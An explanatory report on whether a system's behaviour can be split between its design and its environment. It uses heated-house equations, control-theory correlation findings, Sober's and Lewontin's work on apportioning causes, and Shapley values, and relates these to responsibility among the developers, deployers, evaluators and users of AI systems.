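# Design or environment: what causes a system's behaviour, and who should answer for it

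## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A heating system with a thermostat can keep a house at 20 degrees Celsius all winter by burning more gas on colder nights. Suppose it burned an unusually large amount one January night. The weather explains this, since the system would have burned less on a warmer night. The heating system explains it too, because a heater running at a fixed rate would have burned the same amount as on any other night and let the house go cold.

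The same question arises for most designed systems that adjust to their surroundings, including aircraft autopilots and AI models, and people ask it most urgently after an accident. The maker of a system that has done harm can usually point to something outside it, such as bad weather, a careless user or a test that somebody set up wrongly. One reply is that a well-designed system responds to its surroundings, so what it does depends on both design and surroundings; that nobody can cleanly separate the two causes; and that the maker therefore cannot escape responsibility by blaming the surroundings. Parts of this argument can be found in engineering, philosophy and law, but no single author appears to have made all of it, and a writer who supplies one step is often not concerned with the next.

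### Mechanism, environment and goal

The vocabulary owes most to the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1996), who held in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that an artifact fulfils its purpose through a relation among that purpose, the artifact's character, and the surroundings in which it works. His example is a clock. Its purpose is to tell the time, and its character is an arrangement of gears driven by a spring or a weight. Whether it will tell the time depends on where it is used as well as on its gears. A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston, and useless in the Arctic winter. Building a clock accurate enough to find longitude on a rolling ship was one of the great technical problems of the eighteenth century, and the solution needed delicate features that a mantelpiece clock could do without.

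In this report, the *mechanism* is the designed part of a system, which in the house is the thermostat and the boiler. The *environment* is everything outside the mechanism that affects what it does or what results, including the weather, the walls, an open window and the person who turns the dial. The *goal* is the result the mechanism is meant to produce, here a temperature of 20 degrees. *Compensation* is a change in the mechanism's action that offsets a change in the environment and so keeps the result near the goal.

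The action, burning gas, is distinct from the result, the temperature indoors. Compensation varies the action to keep the result steady, so a claim about what the environment "did" can be true of one and false of the other. The cold night changed the amount of gas burned a good deal but hardly changed the temperature of the living room.

### The four steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

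1. A well-designed mechanism adjusts to its environment.
2. Each of its actions therefore depends on the mechanism and the environment together.
3. Nobody can therefore divide its behaviour into a part that comes from the design and a part that comes from the environment.
4. Blaming the environment therefore does not, by itself, clear the designer.

Simon's book supports the opening pair, though the pair needs a small correction. Adjustment is only one way a designer can protect a result (Simon also lists passive insulation, such as a thick wall), but the general point holds for thermostats, autopilots and anything else that works by feedback.

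The joint dependence in step 2 is much more common than good design. The blog post *the system you deploy is not the system you design* describes a wall meant to shield people from noise. The wall's designer assumes that sound travels at the same speed at every height. In real air the speed changes with height, so the wall concentrates the sound like a lens and makes the noise louder than before at a certain distance behind it. The wall doesn't adjust to its surroundings, but its effect still depends on both the wall and the air. A thermostat does adjust, and it follows the environment closely enough that the weather has almost no effect on the result.

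Simon does not take step 3, though he does not quite deny it either. He calls the division between the inside of an artifact and its surroundings "highly convenient" because it often lets people predict what a system will do from its goal and surroundings, with very little knowledge of its insides. A person can draw a clear line between a boiler and the weather and still be unable to say how much of the gas use is due to each.

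### Two readings of "cannot be divided"

The argument is most likely to go wrong at step 3, because that step can mean two different things. It can be a claim about observation, that someone who only watches a well-designed system cannot tell what is causing what. It can also be a claim about the causes themselves, that even someone who knew everything about the system could not divide its behaviour into a share for each cause.

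The claim about observation has good support. Someone with a winter's record of gas use and indoor temperature, but not of the weather, would see gas use vary while the temperature stayed steady, and would naturally but wrongly infer that burning gas has no effect on the temperature. The computer scientist Richard Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, used simulated controllers to show that this is normal in such systems. Quantities that directly affect one another can have a correlation indistinguishable from zero, while quantities with only an indirect link can be almost perfectly correlated. But Kennaway also says that experiments can recover the true causal relations. Switching off the boiler, for example, would show that it heats the house. So on this reading, step 3 applies to someone who can only observe the system, and not necessarily to a designer with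 a laboratory or an investigator who can rerun the events.

No experiment removes the other difficulty, which is that the amount due to a cause depends on what we compare it with. Suppose the house loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree by which the inside is warmer than the outside. Holding it at 20 degrees then takes 4 kilowatts when the night is at zero, and 6 kilowatts when the night is at minus 10. Even with the system fully known, how much of the 6 kilowatts is due to the weather depends on the comparison. It is 2 kilowatts compared with the night at zero, and all 6 compared with a night at 20 degrees, when the boiler would have stayed off. Similarly, the amount due to the heating system is 2 kilowatts compared with a heater fixed at 4 kilowatts, and all 6 compared with no heater. Each figure correctly states the *difference made*, meaning how much the result would have changed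 if a stated alternative had replaced the cause. The figures are not portions of a total, since those for weather and heating can add up to 4 kilowatts or to 12, depending on the alternatives.

This trouble comes from *interaction*, where the effect of one cause depends on the state of another. When the weather gets ten degrees colder, a boiler with a thermostat puts out 2 kilowatts more, but a heater fixed at 4 kilowatts puts out no more. Joint dependence without interaction doesn't cause the trouble. If two people pour water into a bucket, the level depends on both of them, but anyone who watched can say how many litres each one poured. Compensation is a kind of interaction, so step 1 gives some support to step 3. But philosophers and statisticians have argued at length over whether there is still a fair rule for splitting the total, and evidence that compensation hides causes from an onlooker,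 however strong, does not settle that question.

### What would follow about the designer

The blog post *Avoiding the GIGO trap* (2018) gives a popular version of step 4. GIGO stands for "garbage in, garbage out", the programmers' saying that a computer given bad input will produce bad output. The post calls the phrase lazy because it puts the whole burden on the user or the environment and "lets the device off the hook". It contrasts a sports car that performs on smooth roads with premium fuel with one that performs all the time, and calls building the second a "triumph". This is an attractive view of good engineering but a weak argument about blame. "Triumph" and "generous", the post's word for a public office that copes with customers as they really are, praise people for doing more than anyone could demand of them, so a carmaker who falls short of a triumph does not by that alone wrong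 anybody.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives a better case, an imaginary collision at sea. A crewless cargo ship loses its link to the operator on shore and switches to an AI system for avoiding collisions. It is raining hard, and salt has built up on the camera lenses. The system fails to classify an approaching vessel in time, the ships collide, and several of the other vessel's crew die. The weather was one of the causes, but it does not clear the companies concerned. Rain and salt are foreseeable at sea, so the cameras should have been robust and somebody should have maintained them.

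Everyone in this story can tell the salt from the software. The companies can still be held responsible because they could have foreseen the salt, even if an engineer could calculate what percentage of the failure was due to dirty lenses. Step 4 can therefore be true while step 3 is false. Step 3 also doesn't establish step 4. If nobody can divide the behaviour between design and environment, the designer can't claim that the environment caused most of it, but the injured party can't claim that the design did either.

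People draw two conclusions from step 4. The sweeping one is that the designer answers for everything the system does. This does not follow from the four steps without a further premise, such as that whoever releases a system takes on all of its consequences, and theories of blame differ on whether to accept that premise. The modest conclusion is that responsibility has to rest on something other than causal shares, perhaps on what the designer could foresee, could have prevented, or had undertaken to do. This is easier to defend, but it leaves most of the question of who is responsible unanswered.

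### Four senses of "responsible"

These conclusions differ partly because they use the word "responsible" in different senses. The philosopher Nicole Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2010) distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and traces several common disputes to the differences between them. Four senses are enough here, and they are close to those that Porter and colleagues take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

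*Causal responsibility* means having been a cause of an outcome, whether or not anyone is to blame. Lagnado and Gerstenberg give an example in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*. In a 2012 city council election in Kentucky, Bobby McDonald and his opponent tied at 669 votes each. McDonald's wife had woken about ten minutes before the polls closed and asked whether she should hurry over to vote, and he had told her not to bother. He would have won with her vote, so her absence was a cause of the tie, but he did not blame her for it.

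The same election shows that degrees of causal responsibility need not be shares of a fixed total. Lagnado and Gerstenberg adopt a measure that gives a voter a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have had to change before hers could alter the outcome. In a tie, N is zero for everybody, so every voter scores 1. Porter and colleagues use a weaker test for causal responsibility, which requires only that an actor be *a* cause, meaning a necessary element in some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The thermostat and the cold night both pass this test without having to be ranked.

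*Moral responsibility* is being open to blame or praise for the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three usual conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The owner of the crewless ship could meet all of them, having been able to keep the lenses clean and to foresee what would happen if nobody did. The operator on shore does not. The missing steering command was one of the causes of the collision, but with the link down the operator had no means of sending it. (Porter and colleagues add that the operator might still be to blame for something else, such as failing to raise an alarm.)

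*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and it may exist without blame. For example, an employer may have to compensate the victim of an employee's carelessness even if the employer was not careless.

The last sense is the forward-looking *duty to prevent harm*, which Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. A company that makes cameras for ships has a duty to allow for salt water before any ship sails, even if no ship ever collides. People use the same sense when they say that a country has a responsibility to help an ally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets this sense aside as a statement about what someone ought to do, rather than about whether they are accountable for what they did.

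Step 3 is only about causal responsibility, whereas step 4 is about "clearing" the designer, without specifying of what. The outcome of a case can depend on this difference. If a storm was worse than a shipbuilder could have foreseen, the shipbuilder may be cleared of blame but still have to pay damages, depending on the law. The ship's design would still be among the causes.

### The parties around an AI system

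For an AI system, the mechanism is the trained model together with whatever its maker builds around it. Much of what surrounds a model is its *harness*, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools such as a web browser. The *developer* builds the model, the *deployer* puts it to use, the *evaluator* tests it, and the *user* gives it requests. For example, an airline might rent a model from its developer and turn it into a booking assistant, with its own instructions and a connection to the reservation system. The airline is then the deployer, a separate laboratory that tested the model before its release is the evaluator, and a traveller who types in a question is the user.

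Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can cause harm, but they assume that it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. On this view, those who might have to answer for the harm are people and institutions, and there may be a great many of them.

This complicates the argument, because "the designer" can be more than one party. The developer sees the airline's instructions as part of the environment, while the airline sees them as part of its own design and the model as a component it bought. A developer who blames the environment for a bad booking may therefore be blaming another designer, which has its own duty of care. One organisation can also fill several roles. A developer that tests its own model is also its evaluator, so any faulty test set-up it blames for the model's behaviour is one that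 it built.

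## How does a good mechanism hide the effect of its environment?

A good mechanism hides the effect of its environment by adjusting its own action almost exactly enough to cancel that effect. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that would move the result away from the goal if nothing offset it. Cold weather is a disturbance to a heated house, and a headwind is a disturbance to an aircraft on a schedule.

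Simon describes both how a mechanism's result stays steady and how its action changes. He says that a designer "insulates" the mechanism so that it reaches its goal regardless of most features of its surroundings. His example is the ship's chronometer, the clock used to find longitude at sea. It shows the right time however the ship pitches, so nobody could tell from the dial whether the voyage had been rough. Besides passive insulation, a designer can use feedback, where the mechanism corrects an error after it arises, or prediction, where the mechanism acts beforehand.

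For the changing action he takes a patent of 1919 for a motor controller. The motor drives a planing machine, whose bed slides back and forth. Lugs on the bed push a lever as it travels, and the lever reverses the motor. Anyone who plotted the motor's motion over time would get a curve whose reversals depend on the distance between the lugs. If someone moved the lugs closer together, the motor would reverse more often, with no change to the motor or its controller. The behaviour of a well-designed system, as Simon puts it, "takes on the shape of the task environment". (The lugs are environment only to whoever designed the controller. To the maker of the planing machine they are part of the design.)

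In *The Psychology of Thinking*, another chapter of the same book, he applies the idea to an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but he attributes the complexity to the beach. The ant heads roughly for home and goes round whatever is in the way. Another small creature with the same home, or a machine with a few simple rules for slopes and obstacles, might take much the same route. He then proposes the same of human thinking, but he prefers to count what people have stored in memory as part of the environment they adapt to, not as part of the person. That makes it much easier to say that behaviour reflects the environment, since most of what distinguishes a chess master from a beginner then counts as environment. Someone who treated an AI model in the same way would count the memory in its harness as part of its environment, even if the model's maker had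 built it.

### The house in numbers

The heated house shows how the steady result and the changing action fit together. Let D be the temperature, in degrees Celsius, that the living room would have with the heating off, and let O be the number of degrees that the heating adds. The actual temperature of the room is then

P = O + D.

Suppose the thermostat makes the heating proportional to the shortfall from 20 degrees, with 99 degrees of heating for each degree of shortfall:

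O = 99(20 − P).

Putting the second equation into the first gives P = 1980 − 99P + D, and therefore

P = (1980 + D)/100.

When D is +10, the room is at 19.9 degrees and the heating adds 9.9. When D is −10, the room is at 19.7 degrees and the heating adds 29.7. The weather is 20 degrees colder, but the room is only 0.2 degrees colder because the heating adds 19.8 degrees more. A thermometer marked in whole degrees would read 20 on both nights, but the gas meter would show which night was colder.

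The 99 is the *gain*, which measures how strongly the mechanism responds to an error. With a gain of k, each degree of change in D changes the room temperature by 1/(1 + k) degrees and the heating by k/(1 + k). With a gain of 9, a tenth of any change in D would reach the room, which would fall to 17 on the colder night. With a gain of 999, only a thousandth would. As the gain rises, the room temperature approaches 20 whatever the weather, and the heating approaches 20 − D, which depends on nothing about the thermostat except its setting. So as the thermostat improves, we can learn less about the weather from the room temperature and less about the thermostat from the heating.

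The room never quite reaches 20 on either night, because with this kind of thermostat an error of zero would mean no heating. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* describes the same leftover error in a car's cruise control, which never quite reaches the requested speed if it responds only to the current error. On the cold night, an error of 0.3 degrees produces 29.7 degrees of heating. Kennaway points out that this can be misleading, because the error may be too small for an observer to detect even though it is the only thing the mechanism directly responds to.

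### Causes without correlations

A precise enough thermometer would detect the weather's effect on this house. According to the equation for P, the room gets slightly warmer whenever the weather does, so exact readings of the two would be perfectly correlated, even though the room's temperature changes only a hundredth as much as the temperature outside. But in Kennaway's simulation, the correlation itself disappears.

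He used an *integrating* controller, whose output keeps rising while the result is below the goal and keeps falling while the result is above it. In the house, such a controller would go on turning up the heating until the room was at exactly 20 degrees and would then hold it there. In symbols, the rate of change of O is k(R − P), where R is the goal, and again P = O + D. He set the goal at 0 and the gain at 100, and let the disturbance vary smoothly and at random with a standard deviation of 1. The disturbance took about a second to change much, while the controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to settle. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations:

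| Pair of quantities | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output O and result P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance D and result P | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance D and output O | No, only by way of P | −0.999 |

In runs of this kind, unconnected quantities can easily show correlations of up to about 0.05 by chance, so the top two figures are indistinguishable from zero. The controller had no sensor for the disturbance and got information about it only through the result, which was correlated with neither the disturbance nor the output.

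The correlation between output and result is zero because, with an integrating controller, the error determines how fast the output is changing, not how high it is. Over a winter, the heating rises through any given level about as often as it falls back through it. The room is slightly too cold while the heating is rising and slightly too warm while it is falling, and the two cancel out in the average. Kennaway proves more generally that, under mild conditions, a quantity that varies smoothly within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change. Since the output is nearly a mirror image of the disturbance, the disturbance has almost no correlation with the result either.

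This defeats a large family of methods that infer causes from records alone, because they assume *faithfulness*, which is roughly that there is no causation without correlation. In a control system, effects cancel because somebody designed the mechanism to make them cancel (or evolution did, in the case of body temperature). Defenders of faithfulness concede that two effects could cancel exactly, but argue that this would take a freak coincidence. Neither a longer record nor a small change in the gain brings the correlation back. A researcher who assumed faithfulness and had only these three figures would connect the weather directly with the heater and conclude that the room's temperature had nothing to do with either.

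### The behavioral illusion

Observers can make the same mistake about people. William T. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, complained that psychologists had misapplied control theory, partly by failing to describe control from the point of view of the controlling system. He used the term *behavioral illusion* for a mistake onlookers make when they watch someone compensate for disturbances. They take the compensating movements for the person's behaviour, although the disturbances drive those movements, and often overlook what the person is keeping steady.

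In tracking experiments described in The Psychologist, people used a joystick to control a cursor, for example to hold the cursor still, while a computer pushed it about at random. The cursor's position typically had little correlation with the joystick's movements. A researcher who treated the cursor as the stimulus and the hand movement as the response would have found almost no connection, even though the participants were responding to the cursor all along. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Control and Correlation* gives the example of a driver who keeps to a speed limit of 35 miles per hour. Someone reading the data would see the slope, the accelerator and the brake varying together, and might dismiss the speed as unimportant because it never changes.

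If the researcher also recorded the computer's pushes, the hand movements would follow them closely, but much of this relation may come from the equipment rather than the participant. The house illustrates this. Suppose builders insulate it so well that each unit of heating warms the room by two degrees instead of one, which makes the first equation P = 2O + D. On the cold night the heating now supplies 14.9 units instead of 29.7, and each further degree of cold adds about half a unit instead of one. The heating's response to the weather has halved, although nobody has touched the thermostat. If the owner instead fits a thermostat with ten times the gain, the response changes by less than one per cent.

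*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* quotes a later statement by Powers that the life sciences have treated behaviour as a simple chain of cause and effect with the organism in the middle, and that control theory shows this apparent chain to be an illusion. In a house, the weather affects the thermostat only through the room. The thermostat acts on the room, but the room also acts on the thermostat all the time, so they don't form a simple chain from weather to thermostat to room.

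In an example from Kennaway, a candle next to a thermostat seems to cool the rest of the room, because the thermostat gets warm and turns the heating down. The thermostat responds to its own temperature, so a candle, a crowd of guests and a warm day outside all have the same effect on it. Somebody who noticed that the furnace burned less when the candle was lit might look for a candle sensor that doesn't exist.

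Step 1 of the argument, that a well-designed mechanism adjusts to its environment, needs qualifying. A feedback mechanism adjusts to a reading, so whether it adjusts to the environment as its owner wants depends on what it measures and where, which a designer or installer normally chooses.

### The driver on a hilly road

Economists call this problem "Milton Friedman's thermostat", a name that comes from the economist Nick Rowe. In his illustration, which The American Prospect reprinted at length, a passenger who knows nothing about driving watches a skilled driver hold a car at a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road go up and down but the speed doesn't change, so the passenger could easily conclude that neither pedals nor hills affect speed.

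Milton Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, had used the image to praise the US central bank for keeping inflation low. The velocity of money, the rate at which people spend it, rose sharply during the 1990s until 1997 and then fell sharply. The bank offset both movements by holding growth in the money supply to 3.2 per cent a year during the rise and letting it reach 7.5 per cent during the fall. Someone comparing only money and inflation would have seen money growth more than double while inflation stayed low and fairly steady, and might have concluded, contrary to Friedman's view, that money has no effect on prices.

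Friedman's article does not discuss this trap, which other economists had pointed out much earlier when criticizing him. In *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, Peston (1972) credits Kareken and Solow with observing in 1963 that if monetary policy were perfectly successful, changes in money would have zero correlation with the level of economic activity.

Peston's own model also covers policies that are less than perfect. A target Z, such as national output, depends on its own previous value, on the previous setting U of an instrument such as government spending, and on random shocks e:

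Z(t) = aZ(t − 1) + U(t − 1) + c·e(t − 1) + e(t).

The best available policy is to set U(t) = −(a + c)Z(t), which cancels everything predictable and leaves only the next shock. If a is 0.5 and c is 0.3, this cuts the variance of output from about 1.85 to 1. Yet the correlation between spending and the later output it affects is exactly zero, because nobody could foresee the shock when they set the spending.

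If the government reacts too weakly or too strongly, a correlation appears, but Peston proves that its sign doesn't show whether the policy is helping. Policies that steady the economy can produce a positive or a negative correlation, and so can policies that make it less steady. Correlations can therefore mislead us about imperfect mechanisms as well as perfect ones.

Mistakes of this kind can lead people to blame the wrong thing. Slime Mold Time Mold repeats a textbook story about a sailor who crosses a lake in a straight line by turning her rudder to offset each gust of wind. A well-meaning bystander who knows nothing about wind sees no relation between the rudder and the boat's direction, so he calls for somebody to get her a new rudder, even though hers is working perfectly.

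It is less clear how far the problem extends to an observer who has measured everything relevant. Rowe holds that including both the pedal and the hill in a regression, the standard statistical method for estimating several effects at once, doesn't help, because a good driver moves the pedal in lockstep with the hill. He adds that a clumsy driver doesn't help either. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), gives an example in which regression works. A householder measures the outdoor temperature each morning and sets the heating accordingly, with small random mistakes. With enough data, a regression of indoor temperature on outdoor temperature and heating gets both effects right. The mistakes make this possible because they act as small accidental experiments in which the heating is a little higher or lower than the weather required.

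Regression succeeds here because the householder acts on a measurement of the weather, and his mistakes are unrelated to anything else that warms or cools the house. A feedback controller responds to errors in the result, whatever caused them, so its output depends even on disturbances that nobody has recorded. Kennaway simulated an observer who could measure 90 per cent of the variation in the disturbance. The correlations and standard deviations he reports imply that a regression would estimate the effect of a unit of output on the result at about 0.02 units, when the true figure is 1. Since even a nearly complete record can give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of about fifty, an investigator studying such a mechanism does better to interfere with the system than to keep watching it.

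### Where compensation runs out

No mechanism can offset every disturbance. The conditions in which it can still compensate make up its *operating range*, and outside that range, as Simon puts it, the properties of the inner system "show through". A bridge under ordinary traffic is a level surface for vehicles, and people discover the physical properties of its materials only when they overload it. The motor on the planing machine reverses on demand unless the reversal has to be quicker than the laws of electricity and mechanics allow. An observer learns only what the mechanism has had to do until conditions are hard enough to reveal something about its insides, particularly the part that set the limit.

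Suppose the heating in the house can add no more than 25 degrees.

| D (room with heating off) | O (degrees the heating adds) | P (room temperature) |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| −5 | 24.75 | 19.75 |
| −10 | 25 | 15 |

The heater reaches its limit when D is about −5.25. As D falls from +10 to −5, the room loses 0.15 of a degree. As D falls by 5 degrees more, the room loses 4.75. The roles of the two records have also changed places. Inside the operating range, the room temperature barely moved and the heating followed the weather. Now the heating stays at 25 and the room follows the weather degree for degree. (Whether the missing five degrees are due to the cold or to the small heater is a question about shares, and these figures do not answer it.)

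The thermometer gives almost no warning of this. At D = −5 the room is a comfortable 19.75 degrees, but the heating is at 99 per cent of its capacity. A family that had lived through ten mild winters could not tell from the room temperature whether its heater was limited to 25 degrees or to 40. The manufacturer could have told them on the day they bought it. If blame depends on what people could foresee, as it seemed to in the case of the salt on the ship's cameras, the maker and the owner of a mechanism with a long record of good results may deserve very different amounts of blame.

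When the failure does come, an onlooker can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Rowe's passenger eventually reaches a hill so steep that the car slows down even though the driver holds the pedal to the floor. Pedal and speed are now correlated, but in a way that suggests pressing the pedal slows the car. The American Prospect draws a parallel with election campaigns. An observer may associate a campaign's tactics with its defeat and call the campaign incompetent, when the tactics were the best available response to very difficult conditions.

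Operating range also depends on speed. When Kennaway repeated his simulations with disturbances that changed about ten times faster than the controller could settle, most of the correlations changed, but output and result remained uncorrelated. A mechanism also can't control a quantity more accurately than it can measure it. The thermostat next to the candle, for example, keeps its own spot at 20 degrees while the other side of the room gets cold.

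The effects of a mechanism's failure can also outlast the conditions that caused it. American Scientist describes a cruise control that cannot hold 60 on an upgrade. If it is an integrating controller, it accumulates the shortfall during the climb and may make up for it by going 80 on the other side of the hill. Someone who saw only the descent would find nothing in that stretch of road to explain the car's speed.

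### Studying each side separately

Simon argued that because a good design insulates the mechanism from its environment, people can study either one while knowing rather little about the other. This is nearly the opposite of step 3, the claim that nobody can separate the design from the environment. Whether a mechanism will reach its goal often depends on only a few features of its surroundings, so its designer can ignore the rest. Quite different mechanisms can also do the same job in the same surroundings, as weight-driven and battery-driven clocks do, so people can often predict what a mechanism will do while knowing little about its inside. Economists rely on this when they predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a new sales tax, without knowing in detail how the firm makes decisions. In a footnote, Simon extended the argument, saying he expected some separability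 in all large and complex systems, natural or artificial, though "to a greater or lesser degree".

His claim holds for the house as long as it stays within its operating range. We can predict the room temperature from the thermostat's setting if we know that D will stay above −5.25, since the details of the weather make almost no difference. Predicting the heating requires only the setting and D, because the gain makes almost no difference. An engineer choosing a heater for the house would need to know little more about the climate than how cold the coldest night is likely to be.

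This counts against the broad version of step 3. The argument relied on compensation to make design and environment hard to separate, but compensation is what allows people to study them separately. Doing so still doesn't show how much each contributed to the result, though Simon didn't need to know that because he was interested in what designers and scientists need to know.

The separation also becomes less useful when something goes wrong. On the night when the room falls to 15 degrees, nobody can predict its temperature from the thermostat's setting and the assumption that the weather is normal for the time of year. They need to know about both the environment (how cold it is outside) and the mechanism (how much heat the heater can supply).

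## Can each cause be given a share of the result?

On the night the small heater reached its limit, the living room fell to 15 degrees. The owner might want to know how many of the missing degrees were due to the cold and how many to the heater. The equations for the house give the temperature for any weather and any heater, but the owner also needs a rule for dividing the missing degrees between the two causes, and it is not obvious that one exists.

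### Contribution and difference made

For some pairs of causes, physical laws determine each cause's share of the result. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober begins with a particle accelerated by both gravity and an electrical force, and asks which of them its acceleration is more due to. Newton's law gives the size of the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the size of the electrical force, and the two forces add. Suppose both pull the same way, and gravity alone would produce 3 units of acceleration and electricity alone 5. Then electricity contributed 5 of the 8 units. Removing the particle's charge would also reduce the acceleration by 5, from 8 to 3, so in a case like this there is no need to distinguish how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made.

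Sober then asks the same questions about the height of a person called Jane, which depends on her genes and the environment she grew up in. The question about contribution has no answer here, because her genes could not have produced any particular height without an environment, and there is no common unit for comparing what genes and environment each put in. The question about difference has more than one answer. Sober sets out the alternatives in a table, with genes on one side and environments on the other. The version below uses invented heights in centimetres, and Jane is at the bottom right.

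| | Poor diet | Good diet |
|---|---|---|
| Other genes | 150 | 155 |
| Jane's genes | 152 | 170 |

Whether Jane's diet or her genes made more difference to her height depends on which other genes hers are compared with, and nothing about Jane settles that choice. Compared with the genes in the top row, hers made a difference of 15 centimetres, less than the 18 centimetres her diet made. If the top row had described other genes, with which a well-fed person reached only 145 centimetres, hers would have made a difference of 25.

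A cannon raises the same difficulty within physics. On level ground, ignoring air resistance, a ball fired at 100 metres per second and an angle of 15 degrees lands about 500 metres away. Raising the barrel to 45 degrees increases the range to about 1,000 metres, doubling the speed to about 2,000, and doing both to about 4,000. Of the 3,500 metres gained, the angle alone accounts for 500 and the speed alone for 1,500, and the other 1,500 appear only when both change. The laws of motion are as well known here as they are for the particle, but they don't divide the distance into metres due to the angle and metres due to the speed.

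To show what is missing, Sober imagines that people grow by taking in "height particles", some from their genes and some from their environment. Counting the particles would then show how much each source had contributed to Jane's height. The biologist Richard Lewontin had already drawn much the same distinction in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), using the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But Lewontin thought it would be absurd to compare the volume of the mortar with the volume of the bricks if one man mixed the mortar and the other laid the bricks.

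Even where a cause makes a definite contribution, that contribution need not match the difference the cause makes. In another of Sober's examples, a back-up force acts on the particle only if electricity is absent. If the back-up would supply the same 5 units, electricity makes no difference, because the particle would have accelerated just as much without it. Yet electricity still contributed 5 units of the actual acceleration, and the back-up contributed nothing because it never acted.

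A compensating mechanism behaves like that back-up force. Suppose the owner of the house leaves an oven on, and its heat alone would warm the living room by 3 degrees. The thermostat turns the heating down enough to offset 2.97 degrees of that, so the room gets only 0.03 of a degree warmer. An engineer could measure the 3 degrees' worth of heat the oven contributed, but the oven made almost no difference to the temperature. Heat from an oven and heat from a boiler can be measured in the same units, so this case differs from Jane's. Compensation means that a cause's contribution no longer shows how much difference it made, which is a separate problem from having no contributions to measure.

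Measuring the heat wouldn't help the owner account for the missing degrees either. The small heater contributed 25 degrees of warmth on the cold night, but its fault was the heat it failed to supply, which contributed nothing to the room. Of the two ideas, only difference made applies to the shortfall, and the same is true of many accidents in which something was too weak or somebody did too little.

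### The missing 4.8 degrees

Let the small heater be able to add 25 degrees and a larger one 40. On a mild day the room would be at 0 degrees with the heating off, and on a cold day at −10. The equations for the house then give these temperatures:

| | Large heater | Small heater |
|---|---|---|
| Mild day (D = 0) | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Cold day (D = −10) | 19.7 | 15 |

On the actual night, the room was 4.8 degrees colder than it would have been on a mild day with a large heater. The cold would have lowered the temperature by 0.1 of a degree with the large heater, and the small heater would not have lowered it at all on the mild day. The remaining 4.7 degrees, or 98 per cent of the shortfall, come from the interaction between the cold and the small heater, and appear only when both are present.

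Changing either cause alone would also have prevented almost all of the shortfall. A mild day would have prevented all 4.8 degrees of it, and a large heater would have prevented 4.7. Someone who blames the weather and someone who blames the heater can therefore each truthfully say that changing the cause they blame would have prevented more than 97 per cent of the shortfall, without disagreeing about the facts.

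Statisticians usually deal with interaction by studying many cases instead of one. Even if we can't say how much of Jane's height is due to her genes, we can ask how much of the *variation* in height within a population goes with variation in genes. The usual method, the analysis of variance, splits each person's deviation from the average into an average effect of their genes, an average effect of their environment, an interaction and a random remainder. Lewontin attacked this substitution in his article, which he wrote during a dispute over the inheritance of IQ. He complained that researchers had replaced the first question with the second "almost without noticing it".

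His main argument is that the result depends on who happens to be in the population. Consider a street of identical houses, half with large heaters and half with small ones, where every house has the same mix of mild and cold days. From the four temperatures in the table, the analysis of variance gives:

| Cold days | Variation due to weather | Due to heater | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
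| 1 in 10 | 49% | 5% | 45% |
| 1 in 2 | 35% | 32% | 32% |
| 9 in 10 | 10% | 81% | 9% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.) The importance of the heater seems to rise from 5 per cent to 81 per cent, although the heaters and the four temperatures are the same in every row. A manufacturer could therefore make its heaters seem to hardly matter by collecting its data in a mild winter.

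Lewontin also warned against assuming that removing one source of variation will reduce the total. When half the days are cold, the variance of temperature on this street is 4.3. If every day were cold, the weather wouldn't vary, but the variance would rise to 5.5. He called the apparent separation of causes in such an analysis "a pure illusion". He allowed an exception when effects simply add, so that the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. He also described organisms whose traits hardly change with genes or environment over the usual range of conditions but depend strongly on both outside it. The house behaves similarly.

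Philosophers and biologists have accepted more of this argument for single cases than for populations. The philosopher Robert Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that it makes no sense to give either genes or environment particular credit for one organism's trait. He thinks one of them may well cause more of the variation in a population, but agrees with Lewontin that the analysis of variance is a poor way to measure this. Taylor (2006), in a commentary on Lewontin's article, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the distinction between effects on a trait and the measurable factors behind them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify the percentages in the street example, where the factors (degrees of heating capacity and degrees of cold) are measurable and distinct from the effect.

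### Averaging over both orders

The *Shapley value* is a formula that always produces shares adding up to the total. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it is used to divide a group's earnings among its members. Its inventor, Lloyd Shapley (1967), described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as an unbiased measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To apply it to causes, we introduce them one at a time, note how much each adds to the result, and average each cause's contribution over all possible orders.

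The house has only two causes and so only two orders. Starting from the mild day and the large heater, the shortfall grows as follows:

| Order | Added by the cold | Added by the small heater |
|---|---|---|
| Cold first | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| Small heater first | 4.8 | 0 |
| Average | 2.45 | 2.35 |

The formula assigns 2.45 degrees to the cold and 2.35 to the small heater, which together make 4.8. With two causes, it always assigns each one its separate effect plus half of the interaction. Here the separate effects are 0.1 and 0, and half of the 4.7-degree interaction is 2.35. The owner therefore learns very little about the house from the nearly equal split, since any two causes whose effect came almost entirely from their interaction would have received nearly equal shares.

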